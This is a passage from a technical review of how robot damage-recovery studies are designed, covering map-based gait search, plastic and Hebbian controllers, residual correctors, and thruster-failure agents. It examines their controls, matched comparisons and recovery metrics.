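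Each gait has 36 adjustable numbers, but the map sorts gaits by only six measurements, the share of time each foot spends on the ground. Each share can be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent, which gives 15,625 cells. The program repeatedly picks a stored gait, changes it at random, simulates the result and finds its cell. If that cell is empty or holds a slower gait, the program stores the new gait there. After 40 million simulations, which took about two weeks on a 16-core computer, the map held around 13,000 gaits, each the fastest found for its cell.

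After damage, the simulated speeds are no longer reliable, but they still give the program somewhere to start. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts values with a measure of uncertainty and assumes that similar inputs give similar results. Here it models the gap between simulated and actual speed:

μ(x) = M(x) + kᵀK⁻¹(p − m)

M(x) is the simulated speed of gait x, and μ(x) is its expected speed on the damaged robot. The list p holds the speeds measured so far, and m holds the simulated speeds of the same gaits. The list k gives the similarity of x to each tested gait, and the table K gives the similarity of the tested gaits to one another, with a small allowance for noise.

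After a single test, the formula reduces almost exactly to multiplying the gap by the similarity. Suppose a gait reached 0.30 metres per second in simulation but only 0.10 on the damaged robot, a gap of −0.20. For another gait with a simulated speed of 0.28 and a similarity of 0.5, the expected speed drops to 0.18. A very different gait with the same simulated speed stays near 0.28 and becomes a better candidate. One failure can therefore rule out many gaits that depend on the same leg.

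The robot next tests the gait with the highest value of μ(x) + 0.05σ(x), where μ(x) is the expected speed and σ(x) is the uncertainty. Because the multiplier is small, the robot mostly tries gaits with high expected speeds. It stops when the best measured speed reaches 90 percent of the highest expected speed anywhere in the map. Slow results lower the expected speeds, which makes this threshold easier to reach. If the highest expected speed falls to 0.22, for example, a measured speed of 0.20 is enough. The search also stops after 20 tests, which happened in only two of 240 runs.

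Those runs covered six conditions on a physical robot, with eight separately generated maps and five runs per map. The control was again a hand-designed gait.

| | Hand-designed gait, m/s | After the search, median m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
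| Makeshift repair of one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

The search took a median of eight trials and 66 seconds for the four unrepaired injuries. It took three trials and 24 seconds on the intact robot.

The difference in differences is positive for all four unrepaired injuries, from +0.04 metres per second with two legs missing to +0.12 with a shortened leg. The recovery fraction depends on which of the experiment's two healthy speeds is used as the baseline. For the shortened leg, it is 100 percent with a baseline of 0.24 metres per second and 71 percent with a baseline of 0.32. The control lacks the map, the physical trials and the updating, so the table shows only that the three together help.

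### Taking the map away

Cully and colleagues compared the full method with five reduced versions to separate the effects of its parts. They did this in simulation because months of trials would have worn out the robot. Each version had 480 runs, 80 for each of the six possible missing legs.

| | Median m/s after 17 trials | Median m/s after 150 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.26 | 0.31 |
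| Map, gaits picked at random | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Map, Gaussian process without the simulated speeds | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Map, policy gradient | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| No map, Gaussian process | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| No map, policy gradient | 0.02 | 0.06 |

One version picks 17 gaits from the map at random and keeps the fastest. It reaches about 80 percent of the full method's speed without predicting anything, so most of the full method's advantage over the versions without a map comes from having a stock of good, varied gaits.

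But removing the map also removes the 40 million simulations used to build it, so the two versions without it get as many physical trials as the full method but far less total computation. Cully and colleagues conclude that the map is the most critical component. This is reasonable as a claim about which robot recovers fastest, since the computing is done once per robot design and takes no time after an injury. It doesn't establish that the map's organisation matters, because two weeks of computing might have helped however it was used.

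A matched control would use the same amount of computation differently. For example, it could search for a single very fast gait and adjust that gait after the damage. This might do poorly, because when Koos and colleagues started the competing methods from the hand-designed gait in preliminary experiments, it did not help them. Another control would fill a map by sampling gaits at random. Cully and colleagues built such maps, with 20 million simulations for each method. Random sampling filled about 8,600 cells at an average of 0.06 metres per second, while their own algorithm filled about 13,000 cells at 0.22. That comparison is matched, but it measures only the quality of the maps. The obvious next step was to let a damaged robot search the randomly sampled map.

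The versions that share a map are matched for earlier computation and support a narrower conclusion. Removing the simulated speeds from the Gaussian process lowered the result from 0.26 to 0.20, so those speeds made the search more effective. No version removes only the updating. It would be easy to add one that tries the gaits in order of simulated speed and keeps the best, which would show how much the program gains by learning from each failure.

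All the reduced versions ran on damaged robots, so the comparison has no sham runs. The full method also had an advantage in tuning, because Cully and colleagues chose how far each result spreads to similar gaits partly by testing simulated robots with each leg removed, the same injuries as in the comparison. The effect was probably minor, since the median speed changed by only 12 percent across the whole range of settings they tried.

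### Matching the trials and the preparation

Two studies from October 2026 show that comparisons between recovery methods depend heavily on what the methods share. In *Nine Trials to Recover*, Zhang (2026) gave no method a stock of gaits computed in advance. Every method got nine trials and could fall back on the robot's old gait. Zhang tested 75 simulated soft robots under two patterns of damage, each of which left a fifth of the actuators stuck, and scored each robot on the worse of its two results. A search guided by a Gaussian process improved on the old gait in 69 robots and beat random search by 0.31 units of reward (95 percent interval 0.21 to 0.42), so learning from trials can help even without gaits computed in advance. In the experiments by Cully and colleagues, a Gaussian process without the simulated speeds did no better than random picks, perhaps because nearly every gait in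 their map was already good.

Kim (2026), in *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage*, matched the trials but not the preparation. On a simulated six-legged robot, the new method and a rival modelled on Intelligent Trial and Error chose from the same 24 gaits, with at most ten trials. The new method scored 0.106 higher on a quality scale from 0 to 1. But it had learned from 1,944 recordings of damaged robots, and it received a description of the damage, while its rival had neither. By the definition used here, the injury was announced to one method and not to the other. (Kim states that the rival is not a reproduction of the original.)

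Kim's experiment also included a robot that kept its old gait. The new method beat this robot by 0.086, so the rival method, despite its search, finished about 0.02 below it. One possible reason is that a gait that performs well in a trial of about a second may not keep performing well. Without the unadapted robot, a reader would conclude that both methods produce some recovery, when on average the rival didn't improve the final gait.

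### Who started the search?

In the published outline of Intelligent Trial and Error, the search begins when performance falls significantly. Cully and colleagues say the simplest way to set the threshold is to let the user choose it, and they leave automatic selection and the effects of starting too early to future work. An anecdote from the team suggests that people started the search themselves at least once. BINUS University's *DAMAGE RECOVERY ALGORITHM FOR HEXAPOD* reprints it from *IEEE Spectrum*. When the robot struggled on a newly waxed floor, the team recalls, "We launched our adaption algorithm."

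The robot could probably have detected the damage itself. In the T-Resilience experiments, the on-board camera measured 75 centimetres of travel with the hand-designed gait on the intact robot and at most 26 after any injury, so almost any threshold between those distances would have worked. A false alarm might also do little harm, because the search on an intact robot took 24 seconds and found a faster gait than the hand-designed one. These results don't replace a test in which the robot loses a leg while walking and starts the search based on its own measurement.

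People may also have to help between trials. Verma, Nair and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots*, list Intelligent Trial and Error among the methods that require returning the robot to a starting state. *Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery* (2016) objects that a robot that depends on resets "is not learning autonomously". The method it proposes also prepares behaviours in a simulation of the intact robot, but lets a damaged robot recover on the way to its targets. As with the Cornell robot, the evidence covers only what happens after someone or something has decided that a new gait is needed.

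### Is choosing a stored gait adaptation?

The robot's search counts as adaptation under the definition given at the start. The robot changes how it acts because of speeds measured after the injury, and with other measurements it would have chosen another gait. The version that picks from the map at random also adapts in this sense, since it keeps the gait that the damaged robot walked fastest with, so adaptation can be very simple.

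However, the program computed the chosen gait before the injury, for an intact body. The gait still works because it is robust, meaning that it happens to tolerate the damage. The robot recovers because some of its stored gaits are robust to any given injury and a search process finds out which. In the example that Cully and colleagues illustrate, the robot had lost a middle leg, and many of the gaits that still worked hardly used that leg.

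Sorting gaits by how much they use each leg arguably anticipates leg injuries, even though no simulated robot lost a leg while the map was being built. But maps sorted by the tilt of the body, or by six measures drawn at random from a list of 63, gave similar results.

The search can only find movements already stored in its map, and this limited recovery in a robot arm with eight joints. Cully and colleagues damaged the arm in 14 ways and had it drop a ball into a bin, with 15 runs for each injury. It reached the bin in every run for 12 of the injuries. For the other two, it succeeded in 60 percent of runs with one and 80 percent with the other, because the positions that would have compensated were outside the map. A larger or differently organised map might contain them.

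## Controllers that keep changing, compared with frozen ones

The self-modelling robot from Cornell and the six-legged walkers began to recover only after someone or something had started a search. A controller that keeps adjusting its own parameters doesn't need this trigger, because it is already adjusting when the injury happens. Experiments on such controllers test the adjustment itself, so the obvious control is a controller whose parameters stay fixed. Some of the best-known experiments seem to have had no such control, and a recent one used a control that could not have recovered from any injury.

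### Instability as a trigger

An animal has to keep certain quantities, such as the oxygen in its blood, within limits. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, in a theory he developed from the 1940s on, proposed that when a quantity crosses its limit, the animal's internal organisation keeps changing until the quantity is back in range. *Homeostatic plasticity* applies this idea to an artificial neural network, where connections change strength only when the activity of neurons leaves a set range.

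In 2000, Di Paolo gave this mechanism to simulated robots in *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions*. An evolutionary process selected robots that could approach one light after another while keeping their neurons in a stable range. Di Paolo then swapped the left and right halves of their vision. The robots could no longer reach the lights, and in most cases their neurons left the stable range and the connections began to change. After a long period of failure, the robots approached lights again. They also eventually adapted to drastic changes in the strength of their sensors and motors.

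Nobody told these robots about the inversion or had to decide when they should start adapting. But adaptation was triggered by instability rather than by failure at the task. A robot could steer away from every light with all its neurons in range, and its connections would not change. In *Extended Homeostatic Adaptation*, Iizuka and Di Paolo (2008) made instability correspond more closely to failure by selecting networks that were stable while they did the task and unstable otherwise. These networks coped much better than simpler homeostatic networks with bodily disruptions they had never experienced.

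Both groups in that comparison had plastic connections, so it tests how evolution tied stability to behaviour, not whether the robots needed plasticity. In the abstract of the 2000 paper, Di Paolo describes the same robots before and after the disruption and mentions none with fixed connections.

### A recovery that evolution was asked for

Santos, Husbands and Froese, in *Accommodating Homeostatically Stable Dynamical Regimes to Cope with Different Environmental Conditions*, repeated the inversion in 2010 with a very small agent. It has a round body, two light sensors, two motors and three neurons, each connected to all three. The researchers swapped the sensors every 250 seconds for 15,000 simulated seconds, which gave the agent 30 periods of normal vision and 30 of inverted vision. One of the rules for changing a connection from neuron j to neuron i is:

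Δwⱼᵢ = δ ηⱼᵢ pᵢ zⱼ zᵢ

Here zⱼ and zᵢ are the outputs of the two neurons, ηⱼᵢ is a rate set by evolution, and δ keeps the connection within its permitted limits. The connection changes only when the activity of neuron i, corrected for its bias, is outside the range −2 to 2, because pᵢ is zero within that range. For each connection, evolution could select this rule, one of two others that also include pᵢ, or no change.

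With normal vision, the best agent performed well throughout. With inverted vision, its performance began close to zero and improved steadily over the first 10,000 seconds, until the agent could reach the light with its sensors either way round. Santos and colleagues ran this agent 10,000 times, so this pattern does not depend on a lucky run.

The recovery curve depends on how the agents were scored. In each 250-second period, an agent received a score F, half for reaching the light and half for keeping its neurons stable. Under inverted vision, evolution rewarded 1 − F during the first half of the agent's life and F during the second. This favoured agents that failed early and succeeded later, so the scoring itself selected for a dip followed by a rise. That suited Santos and colleagues, who needed an agent that adapted so they could study how a network's dynamics change as it does so. But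 the curve is weak evidence that plasticity brings recovery from an unforeseen injury. Di Paolo's robots had evolved only under normal vision, so inversion is a fairer test for them.

Santos and colleagues also found that, once the agent had adapted, the same arrangement of connections worked for both kinds of vision, so adaptation had made the agent robust in the sense used here. By then its neurons mostly stayed in range, so little triggered further change.

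That finding suggests two controls that their method does not include. One is a copy of the agent frozen at 250 seconds, just before the first inversion. If it keeps failing whenever its vision is inverted, the later changes were necessary. The other is a copy frozen at 15,000 seconds, which should handle both normal and inverted vision from then on.

A third control would be an agent evolved without plasticity, and it might do well. In *Adapting to Your Body*, Fine, Di Paolo and Izquierdo (2007) describe a simulated agent that adapted to large changes in its sensors on the same kind of light-seeking task, although it had no separate mechanism for slow adaptation. *Evolving spike timing dependent plasticity for single trial learning in robots* (2003) concludes from earlier models of this sort that plasticity is not always necessary for learning and can serve other purposes. If an agent recovers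 while its connections change, something else in the network may therefore be responsible for the recovery.

### Hebbian networks on a damaged quadruped

Najarro and Risi (2020), in *Meta-Learning through Hebbian Plasticity in Random Networks*, did run a control with fixed connections. In a *Hebbian* network, each connection changes according to the activity of the two neurons it joins. Their version uses this rule at every time step:

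Δwᵢⱼ = η (A oᵢoⱼ + B oᵢ + C oⱼ + D)

The outputs of the two neurons are oᵢ and oⱼ. Evolution sets the five numbers η, A, B, C and D separately for every connection, but not the connection strengths, which are random at the start of each run. The network controls a simulated four-legged robot. It receives no reward while it runs and has to organise itself into a working controller using only sensor readings.

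In the control networks, the same evolutionary method set the connection strengths directly, and the strengths then stayed fixed. Both kinds of network evolved on two bodies, one intact and one with a damaged right front leg. Najarro and Risi then tested them on a third body with a damaged left front leg. The figures are average distances over 100 runs of 1,000 steps, with standard deviations.

| Body | Hebbian network | Fixed network |
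|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1,051 ± 113 | 1,604 ± 171 |
| Right front leg damaged, seen in training | 1,019 ± 116 | 1,431 ± 54 |
| Left front leg damaged, not seen in training | 452 ± 95 | 68 ± 56 |

For the unseen damage, the difference in differences is (452 − 1,051) − (68 − 1,604), or +937. The Hebbian network also walked much further on the damaged body, so the result doesn't come only from its weaker score on the intact body. For the seen damage, the difference in differences is still positive, at +141, but the fixed network walked 412 units further on the damaged body, so it would be the better choice if we knew which leg was going to fail.

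These averages come from a single evolutionary run, and Najarro and Risi report that performance on the unseen body varied greatly between evolved solutions, some of which failed to generalise. None of the fixed networks generalised to the unseen body. The Hebbian networks also had 61,440 evolved parameters against 12,288 for the fixed ones, so the comparison does not separate the effect of plasticity from that of having more parameters.

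A larger problem for testing recovery is that the leg was already damaged at the first step. The Hebbian network started from random connections and organised itself on the damaged body, without first developing a healthy gait. The test therefore does not show whether a network that had settled into walking on four good legs would reorganise after losing the use of one.

Najarro and Risi disturbed the intact robot during a run in two tests. In one, they forced all the network's outputs to their maximum for 100 steps, and the robot was walking properly again about 50 steps after they stopped. In the other, they set a third of the connections to zero. The connections had regrown ten steps later, and the robot's performance recovered after a brief drop. Neither test included a fixed network for comparison. A fixed network would still have its old connections after the first disturbance and might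 resume walking. It could not regrow the connections lost in the second test, although it might be able to walk with the remaining ones.

Another test comes close to the missing control. The researchers stopped the updates at different points in the run and found that 30 to 80 updates were enough for good walking. They could therefore have let a network settle on the intact body for 80 steps, copied it, frozen one copy, and damaged the left front leg in both runs. The two copies would have had the same size, history and gait until the injury.

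### A small corrector on a frozen controller

In the Hebbian network, the whole controller changes. Two designs from 2026 instead freeze the trained controller, or *policy*, and add a small part that learns corrections to its commands. This lets engineers keep a controller that someone may have already tested and certified. It also lets experimenters switch off the corrector to get a control with the same frozen policy.

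Jayasinghe, Gontero and colleagues (2026), in *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery*, run the frozen controller on a healthy simulated body and record its movements. After a fault, a corrector compares each joint's position and speed with the recording at the same phase of the gait, and adjusts its own weights to reduce the gap. The correction weakens towards zero unless average reward stays below the best level seen so far. Under moderate faults, the corrector raised total reward by about 66 percent on a simulated runner called HalfCheetah and by about 53 percent on a simulated humanoid.

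A report of a percentage gain in average reward should include the spread across runs, especially for a humanoid. When a humanoid falls, the run normally ends and it receives no more reward. A corrector that prevented a few early falls could therefore raise the average as much as one that improved every run by half, and readers need the individual results to distinguish the two.

The same group's later design, the one that gives the correction more weight as reward falls, spells out how much influence the corrector may have. Jayasinghe and colleagues call these rules a gate. Two of them are limits on the size of the correction, one for the whole body and one for each joint. Another compares directions. If the correction to a joint has the opposite sign to the original command, the gate scales it down. A fourth rule increases the correction for any joint whose error persists. The overall strength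 γ follows reward:

γ = γₘᵢₙ + k (J* − J) / (J* − Jₘᵢₙ)

Here J is the smoothed current reward, J* is its normal level and Jₘᵢₙ is its lowest level since the drop began. The program also caps γ and adds a tiny constant to the denominator. The ratio is one minus the recovery fraction reached so far, so it equals 1 at the lowest point and shrinks to 0 as reward returns to normal. A slight drop and a severe one therefore produce the same strength at their lowest points, because the ratio measures only the fraction of the drop that remains.

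The direction rule assumes that the original command still steadies the robot after an injury, as Jayasinghe and colleagues acknowledge. When a motor weakens, the robot needs more of the same command, which the gate lets through. If a fault reversed a motor, the robot would need the opposite command, and the gate would hold most of it back.

### Matching size and luck

To separate the effect of the gate from that of size, Jayasinghe and colleagues varied the number of rules in the gate separately from the number of features the corrector uses. Every version had the same frozen controller, starting states, perturbations and random seeds. This makes the comparison much more precise, because a run that begins in an awkward posture does so for every version.

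The perturbation was a sudden rise in friction to 2.1 times normal on a simulated Go1, a four-legged robot. A corrector with no gate failed at every size. The table gives the average number of steps to half recovery over 30 runs, with standard deviations.

| Rules in the gate | 1,000 features | 2,500 features | 10,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size limits only | 3,751 ± 485 | 3,834 ± 403 | 777 ± 388 |
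| Direction rule added | 451 ± 282 | 448 ± 138 | 489 ± 173 |
| Strength tied to reward | 400 ± 202 | 409 ± 397 | 448 ± 183 |
| Full gate | 201 ± 65 | 189 ± 90 | 339 ± 282 |

Jayasinghe and colleagues conclude that regulating the correction matters more than enlarging it, and the table supports this when the direction rule is in place. Extra features then don't help, and with the full gate the largest corrector was the slowest on average. But in the first row, going from 2,500 to 10,000 features cut the time by about 80 percent. Size can evidently substitute in part for the direction rule. An experimenter who had tested only two sizes, or only the full gate, would have missed this.

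The results also vary widely between runs. With the third set of rules and 2,500 features, the standard deviation is nearly as large as the average, so a few very slow runs probably pull the average up. All the versions share one frozen controller, so the 30 runs show how much the outcome depends on chance within a run, but not how well a corrector would work on a controller from another round of training.

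The design still lacks a corrector that stops learning when the injury happens. The frozen controller has no corrector, and it receives neither the reward signal nor the movement targets that the corrector uses. The two controllers therefore differ in learning, extra information and extra commands, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of learning.

The main comparisons include no undamaged runs either. These would be useful because the corrector may improve Go1's walking whether or not it is injured. When Go1 became 15 percent heavier, the frozen controller ended at 1.001 times its earlier reward and the version with the corrector at 1.044.

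### Three measures and three rankings

Jayasinghe and colleagues describe recovery with three main measures:

- *Time to 50 percent recovery* is the number of steps until smoothed reward has regained half of what it lost, which is when the recovery fraction first reaches one half. Runs that never get there count as 4,500 steps.
- The *steady-state ratio* is the level at which reward settles, divided by the level before the injury.
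- The *area under the curve* adds up reward over the whole period after the injury and divides it by what the normal level would have given. It penalises both a slow recovery and an incomplete one.

The researchers compared 11 methods on Go1 after its motors had weakened to 76 percent of normal. Five of these are enough to show the disagreement. Recursive least squares is a classical technique that keeps re-estimating its settings from recent data. The researchers trained two other controllers, PEARL and RARL, under varying conditions and froze them before the test. PEARL learned to infer the conditions from recent experience, and RARL trained against an opponent that disturbed it.

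| | Steps to half recovery | Steady-state ratio | Area under the curve | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen controller | Not within 4,500 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 9,562 ± 122 |
| Frozen controller with corrector | 3,962 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 13,520 ± 150 |
| Recursive least squares | 2,230 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 8,961 ± 3,443 |
| PEARL | 3,512 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 18,260 ± 73 |
| RARL | 2,260 | 1.08 | 1.06 | 10,425 ± 2,388 |

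Recursive least squares reached half recovery fastest of all 11 methods, but it ranked seventh by steady-state ratio and ninth by area. It also earned less reward than the frozen controller, which never reached half recovery.

The measure of recovery time can mislead in several ways. A method that makes the initial drop deeper also lowers its own halfway mark. Reward may cross the mark once and fall back, and the measure still counts the crossing. The average may also hide large differences between runs. For example, it comes to roughly 2,250 steps if half the runs recover almost at once and the other half never do. The standard deviation of 3,443 in total reward, against 122 for the frozen controller, suggests that something like this happened.

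RARL's results show a weakness in the other two measures. RARL ranks first on both, with a final reward even higher than before the injury, yet its total reward is well below the corrector's. This is because both measures divide by the controller's own normal reward, and RARL's gait was poor even before the injury. Each run had 500 healthy steps and 4,500 damaged ones. If the area is the average reward over the damaged steps as a share of normal, the published totals imply a normal reward of about 2.0 per step for RARL and about 3.9 for the frozen controller. By the same arithmetic, RARL settled at about 2.1 per step and the corrector at about 2.6, which reverses their order.

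This is the scale problem from the four-cell comparison again, and ratios alone conceal it.

A short recovery time can also describe recovery from a loss too small to matter. On the heavier Go1, the corrector cut the time to half recovery from 1,950 steps to 168, a reduction of 91 percent. But the frozen controller's area under the curve in that test was 1.001, so it lost essentially no reward over the whole period. Removing the direction rule in the same test raised the time from 168 steps to 3,367 but lowered the area only from 1.042 to 1.021, or about 2 percent.

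Recovery time is the right measure when only the first few hundred steps matter, as may be the case for a robot carrying something it must not drop. For a long journey, the right measure is surely the area. Experimenters should choose the measure in advance, like the scale. They should also report how many runs never reached the mark, because an average that counts each of those runs as 4,500 treats them as if they had recovered slowly.

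### A control that had no way to change

Liu (2026), in *Self-Emergence Agent Architecture*, proposes language-model agents whose reflections on their own behaviour alter their lasting dispositions. To test the core of the idea, Liu built a purely numerical version with no language model in it. Each agent is always in one of four states, labelled calm, alert, impulsive and pessimistic, and has a preference V for each. The higher the preference, the more often the agent enters that state. At every step it receives a signal r, which is positive if its current state z suits its changing needs well enough, and it updates the preference for that state:

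V(z) ← V(z) + 0.05 tanh(2r)

Over the first 300 steps, most agents settle into a favourite state. The program then applies what Liu calls a contingency shock, replacing r with −|r| whenever an agent is in its favourite state. The state that used to be rewarded is now always penalized, which counts as an injury because the agent relied on the old rule. The control agents receive the same signal but never apply it, and their preferences stay at zero.

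Liu ran five agents of each kind with 30 seeds each. All 150 full agents switched to a new favourite, in a median of 152 steps, and the share of time they spent in the old favourite fell from 94 percent to 6 percent. For the controls, that share fell from 40 percent to 25 percent. Liu takes this as direct support for the hypothesis that agents adapt better if reflection can change their parameters.

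The difference is very large, but most of it follows from the design. Liu counts a switch when a different state has had the highest preference for at least 20 steps. The controls' preferences never move, so no control agent could have switched. The full agents could hardly have avoided switching, because after the shock every visit to the favourite state can only lower the preference for it. The experiment does measure how long the switch takes and whether the agents settle down again afterwards, which they largely did.

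The shock also had no effect on the controls. It changes only the signal r, and r affects only the preferences, which the controls do not update. An injured control run is therefore the same as a sham run. In Di Paolo's experiment, by contrast, a robot with fixed connections would have steered wrongly as soon as its vision was inverted, so it would have had something to recover from.

The two groups differed before the shock as well, at 94 percent against 40, so the controls had much less to lose. Even their fall to 25 percent is probably not a response to anything. An agent with no preferences would spend about a quarter of its time in each of four similar states. If the favourite is whichever state a control agent happened to occupy most before step 300, its share will start above a quarter by chance and drift back. (The first section described the same effect in the lowest point of a noisy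 curve.)

Liu presents the controls as equivalent to agents that record their reflections as text. But such agents normally reread the text before they act, so it can influence them, whereas the record in the numerical version influences nothing. A fairer control would keep its parameters fixed and still have access to its notes.

The study contains a better comparison. Liu varied the learning rate from 0 to 0.2 in undisturbed agents, and the differences between agents' dispositions grew as the rate rose, then levelled off. Testing the same range of rates after the shock would show how recovery depends on the capacity to change. It would also provide controls that could recover, since an agent with a rate of 0.01 can still change, though slowly.

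### Freezing, scrambling and replaying the changes

Parameters that change after an injury may have drifted the same way without it, so the change alone does not show that the agent adapted. Three proposed controls would distinguish adaptation from drift. All three start from copies of one agent, made at the moment of injury, so that size, training and healthy performance match exactly.

The first copy has its parameters frozen from that moment. Freezing copies of Liu's agents this way would give controls that also spent 94 percent of their time in the favourite state before the shock. After the shock, these controls could stay in that state and score worse for it, provided the experimenter scores both groups on how well their states suit them and not on whether V has moved. The frozen copy needs a sham run too, in which it is frozen but not injured. Najarro and Risi found that a Hebbian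 network's connections keep oscillating while the robot walks, so freezing them at an arbitrary moment could disrupt a healthy robot's gait.

The second copy changes as much as the full agent does, but at random. Perhaps any disturbance is enough to shake a network out of a bad state, in which case the learning rule does not explain the recovery. A hundred equal steps in independent random directions move the parameters only about ten steps from where they began, while a hundred steps in one direction move them a hundred. The experimenter should therefore match the distance from the starting point as well as the size of each step, for instance by drawing one random direction and keeping to it. Experiments on homeostatic networks should also include a copy whose random changes stop when its neurons are back in range. This is close to Ashby's original idea, and such a copy might recover quite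 well.

The experimenter records every parameter change that another agent makes in a separate run and applies the same sequence, step by step, to the third copy. These changes have a realistic size and pattern, but they do not depend on anything the copy has experienced. The recorded agent can have the same injury as the copy, a different injury, or none.

Suppose that the copies all score 90 when healthy and reach these levels after losing the use of a left leg (the numbers are invented):

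| Version | Level after the injury |
|---|---|
| Keeps changing by its own rule | 80 |
| Frozen at the injury | 55 |
| Random changes of equal size | 52 |
| Changes replayed from an undamaged run | 56 |
| Changes replayed from a robot with a damaged right leg | 58 |
| Changes replayed from a robot with the same injury | 74 |

The controller that kept changing scored 25 points more than the frozen one, and neither random changes nor ordinary drift can explain the gain. Replaying the right-leg recording added only three points, so the useful changes were specific to the injury. Replaying the recording from the same injury added 19 points. The robot that made that recording did change in response to the damage, but most of the correction is the same every time this leg fails. The remaining six points may come from responding to events in the particular run.

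If the right-leg recording had brought the level to 79, that would mean the robot makes much the same changes after any injury. An engineer could then replace its learning rule with a fixed routine that runs whenever performance drops.

For a replay to work, the two runs have to start from the same parameters, because a change that helps one network may be meaningless in another with different connections. For a walking robot, the recording should also begin at the same phase of the gait, or corrections intended for a raised leg will arrive while it is on the ground. If a frozen controller has a corrector, the experimenter can replay either the changes to the corrector's weights or the corrections themselves. Only replaying the weight changes lets the corrections respond to the robot's current posture.

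A frozen copy might recover as well as the full agent. That would rule out parameter change as the cause of the recovery, but not adaptation, because a recurrent network can carry evidence about the injury in its activity while its parameters stay fixed.

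## A floating robot with failing thrusters, and a control without memory

To find out whether this kind of memory helps an agent recover, experimenters need a control without it. Castan and Olivares-Mendez included one in their 2026 thruster study, and it did almost as well as the agent with memory. They credit a training feature that both agents shared.

### Weak, dead and jammed thrusters

The robot in the thruster study is a floating platform, which keeps drifting until something pushes it back. It exists only in simulation and moves in two dimensions. It has eight thrusters and a reaction wheel, a spinning wheel that turns the platform by speeding up or slowing down. El-Hariry, Richard and colleagues (2023) had already applied reinforcement learning to platforms of this kind in *DRIFT*.

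A thruster can fail by delivering only part of the commanded force, by producing no force, or by jamming open and pushing constantly regardless of the command. Up to four thrusters fail at once, and no sensor reports their condition.

### A critic that sees the damage

The training method uses two networks. The *actor* chooses the commands, and the *critic* estimates how much reward will follow. Training makes the actor more likely to repeat commands that earn more reward than the critic estimated. Only the actor runs on the finished robot, so the critic can use information that the robot will never have. Castan and Olivares-Mendez gave the critic, but not the actor, the true condition of every thruster.

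Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) used this idea earlier, in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*. They gave an "omniscient critic" the hidden physical properties of a simulated robot arm, partly to make the training signal less erratic. Suppose four of the platform's thrusters are dead and it gets only halfway to its goal. An ordinary critic, which receives no information about the failures, would have predicted success, so training weakens even the sensible commands. A critic with that information would have predicted much less, so the same commands can count as an improvement.

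The study's main comparison involves five agents:

- The recurrent agent, named RAFT, has a small memory that it updates at every step.
- The memoryless agent had the same critic in training but acts only on its current observation.
- The history-buffer agent receives a sliding window of recent data.
- The oracle is told the condition of every thruster at every step.
- The baseline never trained with failures.

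The privileged critic made a large difference. Castan and Olivares-Mendez also trained recurrent agents on the same failures with an ordinary critic, and with four failed thrusters the best of them succeeded in 4.0 percent of runs. RAFT, with a memory of the same size, succeeded in 70.2 percent. They also credit the critic with raising the memoryless agent's success rate from the baseline's 4.8 percent to 66.4 percent. But the baseline had neither the critic nor any practice with failures, so that comparison doesn't isolate the critic's effect.

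### Failure at step 100

In the experiment closest to an unannounced injury, each run lasts 400 steps and begins with healthy thrusters. At step 100, up to four of them fail together, without a reset signal. The table compares success rates (in percent) for these runs and for runs in which four thrusters had failed from the start.

| | Failed from the start | Failed at step 100 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
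| Oracle | 82.4 | 75.5 | −6.9 |
| Recurrent agent | 70.2 | 64.7 | −5.5 |
| Memoryless agent | 66.4 | 61.0 | −5.4 |
| History-buffer agent | 64.4 | 49.2 | −15.2 |
| Baseline | 4.8 | 6.8 | +2.0 |

The oracle learns of the failures immediately, so slow diagnosis cannot explain its drop of 6.9 points. A platform that loses thrusters mid-run may already be moving fast, and it has only 300 steps left to correct its course. The recurrent and memoryless agents lost slightly less than the oracle, so there is no sign that having to notice a change slowed them down.

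The history-buffer agent did much worse. Castan and Olivares-Mendez suggest that its buffer needs time to collect evidence of the new failure. For a while after step 100, the buffer also still contains misleading evidence that the thrusters are healthy, whereas the memoryless agent keeps no old evidence.

Something similar may have happened in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), OpenAI's study of a recurrent controller. When the researchers disabled a joint of the simulated hand mid-run, the controller's performance never quite reached the level it achieved when the joint was disabled from the start. They suggest that its memory may have locked in information about the intact hand, or that it had less time to learn about the broken joint.

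The thruster experiment scores each run only as a success or a failure, so it has no recovery curve. The scores cannot show when a platform regained control or how far its performance fell before that.

### What was the memory worth?

The difference in differences, the injury's effect on the full agent minus its effect on the control, depends here on which runs serve as the comparison. With undamaged runs, it measures how much the memory reduced the loss caused by the failures. Both agents probably succeed in nearly all such runs, since the recurrent agent still managed 96.2 percent with four weakened thrusters. If both score 100 percent:

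D = (64.7 − 100) − (61.0 − 100) = +3.7

Any other healthy score would give the same result if both agents shared it. But 100 percent is the highest possible score, so the recurrent agent might steer a healthy platform more accurately without scoring higher. Suppose a stricter time limit lowered the healthy scores to 90 and 86 percent and left the injured scores unchanged. D would then be −0.3, and the 3.7 points would look like a general advantage unrelated to injury.

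There is some reason to take this seriously, because in a test that varied the severity of the damage, the recurrent agent's positioning error was little more than half the history-buffer agent's even with no damage. Comparing the errors of the recurrent and memoryless agents on undamaged platforms would show whether the ceiling hides a difference between them too.

With failures present from the start as the comparison, the result is:

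D = (64.7 − 70.2) − (61.0 − 66.4) = −0.1

This figure measures whether memory helps more when thrusters fail mid-run than when they are broken from the start, and apparently it doesn't. But a recurrent agent that starts with broken thrusters isn't told about them either, so it also has to find out. The subtraction removes whatever its memory contributes in both situations.

The nearly equal drops alone can't show that the critic, not the memory, is the main source of adaptation, although Castan and Olivares-Mendez take them as confirmation of this. If the recurrent agent had gone from 95 to 89.5 percent and the memoryless one from 65 to 59.6, the drops would be the same, but memory would add about 30 points in each situation.

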